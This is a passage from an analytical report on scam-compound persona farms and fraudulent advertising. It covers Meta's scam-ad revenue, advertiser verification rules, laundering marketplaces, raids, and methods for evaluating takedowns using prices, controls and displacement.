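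*Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity* (Gurley and Allen, 2026), produced for the British regulator Ofcom, collects the views of people who had worked on fraud inside large platforms. The interviewees said that repeat offenders place most fraudulent advertisements. A platform can often recognise these offenders by their devices, internet addresses, payment details or the way they name email accounts.

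A platform can remove far more of a farm's accounts if it links those that run on the same phone. Suppose it catches 1 per cent of the accounts each month, and each phone runs 61 accounts, as at Prince Group. If the platform removes only the accounts it catches, the farm loses 1 per cent a month. If it also removes every other account on the same phone, an account survives only when none of the 61 is caught. The chance of that is 0.99 to the power of 61, or 54 per cent, so the farm loses 46 per cent a month. This assumes that the platform catches accounts independently of each other.

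The same rule can hurt honest users. Interviewees warned that one signal is never enough, because people move house and families share accounts. A small business can also lose its advertising account because it hired a consultant who had run fraudulent advertisements elsewhere.

Interviewees also favoured a delay between opening an account and advertising to a large audience. This would hurt sellers who want a thousand well-targeted views in ten minutes before disappearing. It would have less effect on a farm that can leave accounts to age, as the makers of the 575,000 dormant accounts in Pakistan did. Waiting a month would cost the cheap influence farm in the earlier budget about 8 cents per account for phones and connections.

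A limit on messages to strangers has a similar weakness. Safeer Koorimannil, the trafficked worker who posed as Ella, targeted about 50,000 people in a month. If he used 36 profiles, he approached about 46 strangers a day from each. With a limit of ten a day, he would need 167 profiles to reach as many people. At the low prices used earlier, the extra 131 would cost his employer about $130 a month. But the platform would also have more accounts to link, so the two measures work better together.

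### What Meta earns from scam advertising

Better detection achieves little if platforms don't act on what they find. Gurley and Allen's interviewees said that platforms may ban someone for one piece of illegal content but keep an advertiser who has posted 15 pieces of fraudulent content. They also pointed out that a platform pays nothing when an advertiser cheats one of its users, whereas a shop pays a fee when a customer disputes a purchase.

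In November 2025 Reuters published figures from Meta's internal documents in articles reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta had estimated that 10.1 per cent of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he didn't give a corrected figure.

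The $16 billion includes illegal gambling and dubious health products as well as fraud. A narrower estimate, more useful for scams, covers only advertisements with clear signs of fraud. Meta's staff calculated that the company showed users 15 billion of these a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. That is about $1.28 per thousand views. Neither the $16 billion nor the $7 billion covers persona farms alone, since fake shops also buy such advertisements.

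Meta banned an advertiser only if its software calculated at least a 95 per cent probability of fraud. If 100 advertisers were each 90 per cent likely to be fraudulent, about 90 would be scammers, but Meta would ban none. Lowering the threshold to 90 per cent would remove the scammers, but Meta would also ban about ten honest advertisers and lose the revenue from all 100.

Under a policy it called "penalty bids", Meta charged such advertisers more in its advertising auctions instead of banning them. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. Whether a higher price deters a scammer depends on how much each reply is worth to them. An experiment by the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz gives a rough idea of what a reply costs. He planned to spend about $300 on advertisements promising returns of 10 per cent a week. More than 20,000 people saw them, well over 100 clicked,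 and more than three dozen made inquiries. If Horwitz spent the full $300, each inquiry cost about $8.

If the rough figures suggested for Date Bait applied here, a tenth of those people would have paid $300 each. An inquiry would then have been worth $30 on average, or $24 after a launderer took a fifth. Ignoring staff costs, the price of advertising would have to triple to use up that $24. This is only an illustration, because Date Bait's victims answered a different kind of advertisement, but it suggests that a modest penalty would raise Meta's income from a successful scammer without driving the scammer away.

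Meta also limited how much revenue its fraud team could give up. According to a February 2025 document, the team's actions could cost the company no more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue that half-year, or about $135 million. That is under 4 per cent of the $3.5 billion Meta earned every six months from scam advertisements with higher legal risk. Stone said the 0.15 per cent came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

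Meta's Chinese business provides the best evidence that the company could do more. Chinese advertisers spent over $18 billion with Meta in 2024, and its staff estimated that 19 per cent of this paid for scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9 per cent in the second half of the year, a drop equal to about $1.8 billion a year at 2024 revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 per cent. Stone said that the company had always meant the team to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

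Meta also neglected scammers' free messages, which bring it no advertising revenue directly. In 2022 its staff found a network of at least 100,000 accounts posing as American soldiers and sending millions of messages a week. In 2023 users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent. The cost of reviewing reports probably explains this neglect, as Meta had laid off staff and put its money into virtual reality and AI.

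Stone said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. That is encouraging, though part of the fall may come from people who stopped reporting because they expected Meta to ignore their reports.

### Making advertisers prove who they are

A platform can check every advertiser's identity before running their ads. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, carried a later Reuters article on how Meta responded to governments that wanted these checks.

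Taiwan required platforms to verify financial advertisers first, and later all advertisers. It threatened a fine of $180,000 for every scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. In 2025 Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000, for four violations, so the threat of larger fines seems to have influenced the company more than the fines it received.

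In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29 per cent. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that investment scams fell by 96 per cent over a year and impersonation scams by 94 per cent. But the ministry counted particular types of scam, and it had also introduced an AI scanner and a public reporting site. Meta's figure is the better estimate of the effect of verification alone, although Meta had an interest in a low number. None of these figures measures how much money victims lost.

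Verification may be less effective than expected because scammers can pass the check or use an account that has already passed. Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that refers to the total amount, verified advertisers still produced a third of it.

The cost of passing verification depends on how often a farm has to do it. A $200 forged document is less than 1 per cent of the $22,500 a month that the Doppelganger campaign spent on Facebook advertisements, but a scammer who loses an advertising account every day would need $6,000 worth of documents a month. Horwitz found an easier way round Meta's controls by renting accounts from advertising agencies for $30 or less each, though these accounts couldn't place advertisements in Taiwan or Singapore.

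When Taiwan blocked advertisements, Meta's system showed them more often to people in other countries, which recovered much of the lost revenue. Meta staff wrote that the harm would move too. A national rule can therefore protect the people it covers while having little effect on a farm that is willing to defraud people elsewhere.

Countries also differ in which advertisers they check. The last column shows whether the check would apply to a fake dating service like Date Bait.

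| Place | What the rules check | Applies to a fake dating service? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and Singapore | Every advertiser's identity | Yes |
| European Union | Who is behind an advertisement and who paid for it, plus authorisation to sell financial services under pending rules | The names only |
| United Kingdom | Authorisation or approval for advertisements of regulated financial products | No |
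| Australia | A licence for financial advertisers | No |

A licence check suits fake investment advertisements, because a scammer can't easily get a financial licence. But a farm can advertise romance or a job first and mention the investment weeks later. British law also requires large platforms to take proportionate steps against fraudulent advertisements of any kind. Ofcom's code explaining how to do this was still a draft in July 2026.

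### Making platforms pay

Meta estimated in internal documents that verifying all advertisers would cost roughly $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of revenue. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that would be as much as $7.9 billion a year in lost sales. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements, far too little to make verification worthwhile. Another internal analysis found that rules in Europe and Britain making Meta liable for users' losses could cost it as much as $9.3 billion, which would give it a much stronger financial reason to verify advertisers.

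In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), issued on 3 December, the European Commission accuses Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements and suggests advertiser verification as a remedy. A final decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum would exceed $12 billion. Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements in a year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

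Under a new EU regulation on payments, a bank will have to refund a customer who approves a payment to a scammer posing as the bank's employee, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. If a platform knew about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it, the bank can recover the money from the platform.

This rule will cover only part of what persona farms do. It makes banks refund customers who pay someone posing as a bank employee. A bank wouldn't owe a refund to someone who sends savings to a fake romantic partner, so it would have nothing to recover from the platform. Platforms also become liable only after someone tells them about the fraudulent content, which gives them little reason to look for it themselves.

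The regulation isn't law yet. The member states adopted it by 27 votes to none on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Finologee, a financial-technology vendor, so banks and platforms have until at least autumn 2028 to comply with most of it.

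Regulators who want to reward good results also have to choose a measure that a platform can't easily manipulate. Japanese officials judged Meta by searching its public library of advertisements. Meta's staff found out which words people searched for, ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. This removed real scams, but it also made the platform look cleaner than it was. Japan didn't impose the verification rule that Meta had feared. Stone said there was nothing misleading about removing scam advertisements.

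Gurley and Allen's interviewees described another way platforms could make their figures look better. A platform that bans links to pages where advertisements fill more than 30 per cent of the space could quietly raise the limit to 80 per cent, and its count of violations would fall. They suggested giving regulators the full history of such definitions.

### Getting the money out

Victims who pay by bank transfer usually send the money to a mule account, which belongs to someone who has lent, sold or been forced to hand over access to it. A launderer then quickly moves the money on, often through several more accounts. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers tricked into making a domestic transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a financial reason to look for mules. Unlike the planned European refund, the British one can cover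 romance and investment scams.

The European regulation will require the receiving bank to freeze any transaction it finds suspicious. It will also extend name checks, which compare the account holder's name with the one the customer typed, to every transfer. These checks should expose an "investment company" whose account belongs to a student, but a scammer can get around them by giving the victim the student's name and a reason the account is in that name.

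Other victims pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze the coins in a specific wallet, which nobody can do with bitcoin, but they have to act before the launderer exchanges the coins for something else.

Even so, freezes can cut profits more than higher account prices would. If investigators froze one payment in ten, monthly profit per account at the cheap fraud farm in the earlier example would fall from $37 to $32. A tenfold rise in the price of verification codes would reduce it only to $34.

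Scammers find launderers through escrow marketplaces. The largest was Huione Guarantee, a Cambodian-linked business that operated on Telegram. Merchants there sold money laundering, stolen data and equipment for compounds. The marketplace held deposits, so criminals who had never met could trade without much fear of being robbed.

Telegram removed Huione Guarantee's channels in May 2025, and the US Treasury later cut its parent company off from American banks. Many of the traders moved to Tudou Guarantee, a rival on the same app in which Huione already owned a stake. Although there were few such marketplaces, closing one didn't stop the trade, because a replacement needs only some channels, a wallet and a reputation for returning deposits, and Tudou already had all three. The spam sellers' banks took much longer to replace because a new bank had to approve each merchant. A ban on escrow markets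 would probably be more effective if Telegram removed the successors as soon as traders arrived, before traders learned to trust them.

### Prince Group after the indictment

On the day prosecutors announced the charges against Chen Zhi, Prince Group's chairman, they filed a civil forfeiture complaint against his 127,271 bitcoin. Civil forfeiture is a claim on the property itself, so the government can pursue it without convicting the owner. Chen had kept the keys to the wallets holding the bitcoin himself, according to the US Department of Justice.

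The seizure took Chen's savings but did not stop the compounds' daily income. Savings matter most after a raid, when an owner has to replace workers. Some compounds claimed to have spent $4,500 on each worker. At that rate, restaffing a 10,000-person complex would cost $45 million, or 0.3 per cent of the $15 billion in seized bitcoin. An owner without savings has to borrow the money or rebuild slowly.

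The American and British governments also imposed sanctions on Prince Group. Prosecutors describe it as a conglomerate with dozens of businesses in more than 30 countries, and allege that some of those businesses laundered scam proceeds. Sanctions make it hard for such businesses to use banks. Sanctions have less effect on a scam operation that collects cryptocurrency, unless it relies on those businesses to convert the cryptocurrency into cash.

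Chen was still at large when the charges became public. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China, so an American trial is unlikely in the near future. Without one, the payroll and profit ledgers that prosecutors might have produced in court may stay private, which would make the group's size harder to estimate.

Thousands of people left Cambodian compounds in the weeks after the arrest. Managers may have feared they had lost their protection. But the departures didn't shrink the industry for long, if at all, since the number of people forced into scam work was still rising in July 2026.

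### Raids, bribes and the people inside

Compound owners can save money by bribing officials to warn them of raids. Suppose an owner has 1,000 workers and expects a raid every three years. Replacing them all at $3,000 to $4,500 each would cost $3 million to $4.5 million, or about $80,000 to $125,000 for each month between raids. The owner could pay that much for reliable warnings and be no worse off, even before counting lost income. If police raid more often but officials keep selling warnings, the owner will be willing to pay a larger bribe because he would expect to lose more without them.

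Prosecutors allege that Prince Group paid such bribes in several countries. An outside government can't easily stop such payments, but it can act on supplies that local officials don't control, such as satellite internet. In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. A compound that loses its satellite link can use a phone network or a cable from across the border if one is available. Owners have kept building compounds in Myanmar since that autumn's crackdown, so they evidently expect to get online.

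Emptying a compound can also harm the people it is supposed to help. Many of the 7,000 people who left compounds on the Thai border in February 2025 spent weeks in crowded holding camps, waiting for their governments to take them home. Other compounds can easily recruit people who leave without money or a passport. If police treat these people as criminals, they have little reason to explain who ran the site. The budget for a raid should therefore cover shelter, interviews and flights.

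### The joint operations of 2026

Two operations in 2026 tried to disrupt several parts of the business at once. The first, in June, removed more than 1.4 million accounts and led to 63 arrests. The second, in October, focused on West Africa and included raids in Ghana in September. Starks (2026), in *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation*, reports 28 arrests, 117 rescued trafficking victims and hundreds of seized devices. Meta removed more than 3.7 million accounts, groups and pages.

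The October operation removed over twice as many accounts as the one in June but led to fewer than half as many arrests. The account totals aren't quite comparable, since October's also includes groups and pages. Neither total shows how many of the accounts were live or had reached anyone.

The 117 trafficking victims show that not all West African scams come from small paid teams like Voodu's. If a large share of the region's scammers are captives, a crackdown there needs to provide for released workers in the same way as one in Myanmar.

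Investigators also identified more than $11 million that they might be able to freeze. Chinese-language laundering networks alone handled that much about every six hours in 2025. Matthew Floyd of the FBI said that identifying assets was "the easy part", because investigators then need enough evidence to seize them legally. The owners can move the money while investigators gather that evidence.

The companies involved included Meta, Google, OpenAI, Starlink and the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance and Coinbase. Together they can see a farm's accounts, drafts, internet connection and wallets, which no single company can. Participants shared more than 30 leads on scam centres, and Floyd said the agencies would meet regularly. A farm can prepare for a single week of removals by keeping spare accounts, but it would have more trouble if investigators used the October leads to find the spares.

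## Checking whether a disruption worked

Announcements of a disruption usually lead with the number of accounts removed, such as the 1.4 million in the headline of Fadilpašić's report on the June 2026 operation. That number is easy to collect, but it can rise for opposite reasons. The example farm keeps 6,000 accounts live, and each lasts 30 days, so the platform removes 6,000 a month if every account ends in removal. That total could double in three ways.

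| What changed | Live accounts | Removed per month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| The farm doubled in size | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| The platform found accounts in half the time | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Accounts became cheaper, so the farm opened 6,000 extra ones that the platform removed at sign-up | 6,000 | 12,000 |

The monthly total looks the same in all three cases, though only faster detection is good news. A falling total is just as ambiguous, because the farm may have shrunk or become better at hiding.

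### What to measure instead

Better measures exist, but each has an innocent explanation that an analyst has to rule out.

| Measure | Sign of success | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Price and stock of verified accounts | Price rises, stock falls | Demand rose, or a cheap vendor dropped out of the data |
| Account life | Shorter | Operators are discarding accounts themselves |
| Time until the operation returns | Longer | It has returned, but nobody has recognised it |
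| Reach per account | Lower | The farm has moved to private messages |
| Victim losses | Lower | Victims are reporting late or not at all |
| Pay in recruitment advertisements | Higher | Wages rose everywhere |

Account life is easy to misread. *Beyond the Prank* (2026) draws on interviews with people who deliberately waste technical-support scammers' time. One said that call centres rotate their phone numbers constantly, often using one for less than a day, partly because so many people now call to bait them. Getting such a number disconnected after 20 hours would achieve very little.

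The number of recruitment advertisements can also mislead, because compounds advertise to replace workers they lose in a raid. Higher pay offers would be better evidence that workers had become hard to find.

### Buying accounts to test a platform's defences

Researchers can measure price and quality together by buying accounts. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents. Individual sellers' prices hardly changed, and 70 per cent of orders arrived within a day. The researchers took this as a sign that Twitter was putting little pressure on the sellers.

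The researchers used the accounts they had bought from 27 sellers to find others from the same sellers, by looking for patterns in the names and in how the sellers' software filled in the sign-up form. They found several million, which Twitter suspended. They estimated that these made up 95 per cent of the fraudulent accounts the sellers had registered.

Immediately after the disruption, the researchers ordered more accounts from the ten sellers they thought had the largest stocks. Of the 14,067 accounts that arrived, 90 per cent did not work. One seller complained that all the sellers had lost their stock. Two weeks later the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, and only 54 per cent did not work on arrival, because the sellers had created new ones.

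Twitter's suspensions hurt the sellers' customers, though much of the effect disappeared within two weeks. If a buyer paid 4 cents per account and got no replacements for dead ones, a working account cost 40 cents just after the suspensions and about 9 cents two weeks later. Asking prices never rose appreciably, so an analyst watching only those would have missed the effect. To make it last, Twitter would have had to catch new accounts at sign-up, which Thomas and colleagues were by then helping it to do.

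Twitter also used appeals to estimate the harm to honest users. The owners of only 0.08 per cent of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and Twitter's staff judged that 93 per cent of those requests came from fraudsters. That leaves about six honest users per 100,000 suspensions, or somewhat more if some honest users never appealed.

*Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) tracked the prices that 14 sellers charged for phone-verified Google accounts. Prices fell by 30 to 40 per cent as sellers began using free internet phone numbers, which saved them the cost of SIM cards. The fall was an early warning that phone verification was failing.

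In January 2014 Google blocked some of these numbers and limited others to one account each. It set the same limit for numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies. Prices returned to their earlier level, 43 to 67 per cent above their low point. The study didn't compare these prices with prices for other companies' accounts, so something else could have caused the rise, but the timing fits Google's changes well.

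The researchers bought more accounts in April to see how the sellers had reacted. One carrier had supplied the numbers for 80 per cent of the accounts in the earlier purchases, but only 12 per cent in April. Some sellers had moved to internet phone services that were new to the researchers. The price was a better measure of Google's success than abuse from that one carrier, because it showed that sellers were paying more for numbers, whatever the source. Judged by the carrier alone, the disruption would have looked almost completely successful.

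### How long police action lasts

The most careful work on the effects of takedowns is about a different illegal service, websites known as booters. They charge a few dollars a month to flood a victim's internet connection with traffic (a distributed denial-of-service, or DDoS, attack). Like vendors of verification codes, booters sell a cheap service to many customers and can reopen under a new web address.

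*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two rounds of domain seizures. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. Twenty-five of the booters returned, after a median of 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had lost domains in the first round. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours.

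When sites return quickly, it suggests that the disruption failed, but those that returned after the first round had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the seized ones, which suggests it worked. Neither the speed of return nor the number of visits shows what happened to victims, so the researchers also took counts of attacks from four sources.

| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the first round | Change after adjusting for season and trend | Same adjusted change at Christmas 2021 |
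|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy servers (HOPSCOTCH) | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| Decoy servers (AMPPOT) | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24%, not significant |
| A security company's customers (NETSCOUT), for the type of attack that booters favour | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own figures | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9%, not significant |

The two right-hand columns convert the study's regression coefficients into percentages. For example, a coefficient of −0.5 means that attacks fell to 61 per cent of the number expected, since *e* to the power of −0.5 is about 0.61.

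In three of the four sources, attacks fell by a similar amount over Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown (last column). Vu and colleagues think the 2022 seizures probably contributed to that year's fall, because attacks fell significantly in all four sources, but they treat the measured fall as an upper limit on the seizures' effect. The fall lasted six weeks at most, about as long as the one after a similar operation in 2018. The May 2023 seizures had no clear effect.

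Some operators had prepared for a seizure. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) traced a booter that lost its domain in the 2018 operation. Its operators had registered a spare domain six months earlier, and three days after the seizure the spare was among the world's million most visited sites. A persona farm with aged accounts in reserve could recover just as quickly.

A much cheaper measure worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people in the UK that such attacks were illegal. According to earlier research cited by Vu and colleagues, attacks on British targets stayed flat for those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped. A simple before-and-after comparison would not have shown this effect, because the number of attacks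 on British targets barely changed.

Warnings probably wouldn't have much effect on persona farm owners, who know that fraud is illegal. By contrast, many booter users wrongly think the service is lawful, and police believe that many customers are minors. But the six-week recovery is still a useful benchmark for other services that are easy to reopen. Someone who evaluates a disruption for only a month could mistake a pause for a lasting effect.

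### Prices after SIMCARTEL

The SIMCARTEL raid of 10 October 2025 should be a good test of whether seizing SIM farms makes fake accounts more expensive, because police shut down a large supplier on a known date while the Cambridge index was recording vendors' prices and stock every day. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of prices before and after the raid. The Cambridge team's analysis used data that ended in July 2025, and the team wrote in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* that nobody had studied this market systematically before.

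The index might not show the effect directly. ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* identifies GoGetSMS and ApiSim as SIMCARTEL's main websites. Neither is among the four vendors that The Jerusalem Post lists as the study's sources. Those vendors' prices would have risen only if SIMCARTEL's customers switched to them or if they had been reselling its numbers.

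Other events also disturbed the market. Vendors had withdrawn Russian numbers in September. SMS-Activate, one of the four vendors, closed without notice in late December, according to *What Happened to SMS-Activate?* (2026), a page by its competitor Twoline. Twoline attributes the closure to some mix of payment, supply and regulatory problems. That leaves about 11 weeks to look for an effect of SIMCARTEL alone, long enough to detect a six-week disruption.

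When a vendor closes, the index can move even if nobody changes a price, because the index gives more weight to vendors with more stock. Suppose one vendor offers 900,000 codes at 10 cents and another offers 100,000 at 30 cents. The weighted average is 12 cents. If the cheaper vendor closes, the average jumps to 30 cents. Buyers are worse off if they have to use the expensive vendor, but not if they can find 10-cent codes from a seller outside the index. An analyst should therefore compare only vendors that were open throughout, and report the lost stock separately.

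There is a little evidence that the supply of numbers in Latvia survived. In late September 2026, police in Riga found another network that rented out numbers for opening accounts, with 150 SIM boxes and about 4,450 active cards, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvian police seize 150 devices in SIM-card scheme probe* (2026). It had about a ninth as many active cards as were seized from SIMCARTEL. The network may have grown to fill the gap SIMCARTEL left, or it may have been running all along. Records of when its owner bought the boxes would help settle which.

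### A comparison with unaffected countries

To measure the effect of a raid like SIMCARTEL, an analyst can compare countries whose numbers the raided service sold with countries whose numbers it didn't. The service offered numbers from more than 80 countries, and the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index covers 198 countries and regions, so many countries would be available for comparison. Police records of the seized cards would show which countries lost the most supply.

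Suppose the average figures for the six weeks before and after the raid were as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per code, affected countries | 20 cents | 26 cents | +30% |
| Price per code, unaffected countries | 25 cents | 30 cents | +20% |
| Codes in stock, affected countries | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | −30% |
| Codes in stock, unaffected countries | 2,000,000 | 1,900,000 | −5% |

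Prices were rising everywhere, so the raid can't explain the whole 30 per cent rise in the affected countries. If prices there would otherwise have risen by 20 per cent too, the raid raised them by about 8 per cent (1.30 ÷ 1.20). By the same method, the raid reduced stock by 26 per cent (0.70 ÷ 0.95). The comparison uses percentages because prices differ so much between countries that a rise of 5 cents would be trivial in Japan but very large in Britain.

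The result depends on the assumption that both groups would have moved together without the raid. The analyst can check whether they moved together in the previous year, and can also repeat the calculation for 100 earlier dates on which nothing happened. If 30 of those dates also show a rise of 8 per cent or more, the result is probably noise.

Test purchases should accompany the price data to show whether the share of working codes has changed. Repeating the comparison after three and six months would also help.

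The same method would suit Britain's ban on SIM farms, which the University of Cambridge has suggested tracking with the index. European countries without a ban could be the control group.

### When displacement looks like success

Suppose a farm finds 100 victims a month on each of two platforms. The first platform improves its defences, and the farm then finds only 20 a month there. But the farm moves most of its staff to the second platform, where it now finds 175 a month.

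| Method | Apparent effect |
|---|---|
| First platform's own figures | 80% fewer victims |
| First platform, with the second as a control group | 89% fewer victims |
| Both platforms added together | 2.5% fewer victims |

Using the second platform as a control group made the error worse, because the farm had moved there. The first platform fell to 20 per cent of its old level, while the second rose to 175 per cent. The calculation divides the first figure by the second, so every victim the farm finds on the second platform makes the first platform's defences look more effective.

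With prices, displacement has the opposite effect. If buyers who can't get Latvian numbers switch to Polish ones, they push up the Polish price, so an analyst who uses Poland as a control will underestimate the effect of the raid. This problem should be smaller for WhatsApp codes, since buyers often need a local number.

The best protection is to choose a control group the farm is unlikely to move to, and to add up the total across everywhere it might go. Investigators can also look for displacement directly. After the booter seizures, police redirected the seized domains to a page run by Vu and colleagues, who could then see which other seized sites visitors went to next. About a quarter of the IP addresses that visited one seized site also visited another, so many customers evidently knew of alternatives. The two largest booters survived both rounds of seizures but absorbed little of the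 displaced business after the first. New, smaller sites accounted for the recovery.

Police who seize a website selling verification codes could count its visitors and compare that number with changes in stock at the vendors still open. For a fraud farm, payment records are more useful, because a gang that has changed its platform and personas may still use the same wallets. Investigators can also ask victims where they were first contacted. If total losses stay level while the share of victims first contacted on one platform falls, the farm has probably moved to another platform.

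Loss figures need time to settle before anyone concludes from them that a disruption worked. A romance scam can take weeks to reach the first payment, and victims may not complain for months. Investigators should count losses by the date of payment and compare each month's total as it stood the same number of months after that month ended. Otherwise the most recent months will look like an improvement, whatever the police or the platforms did.
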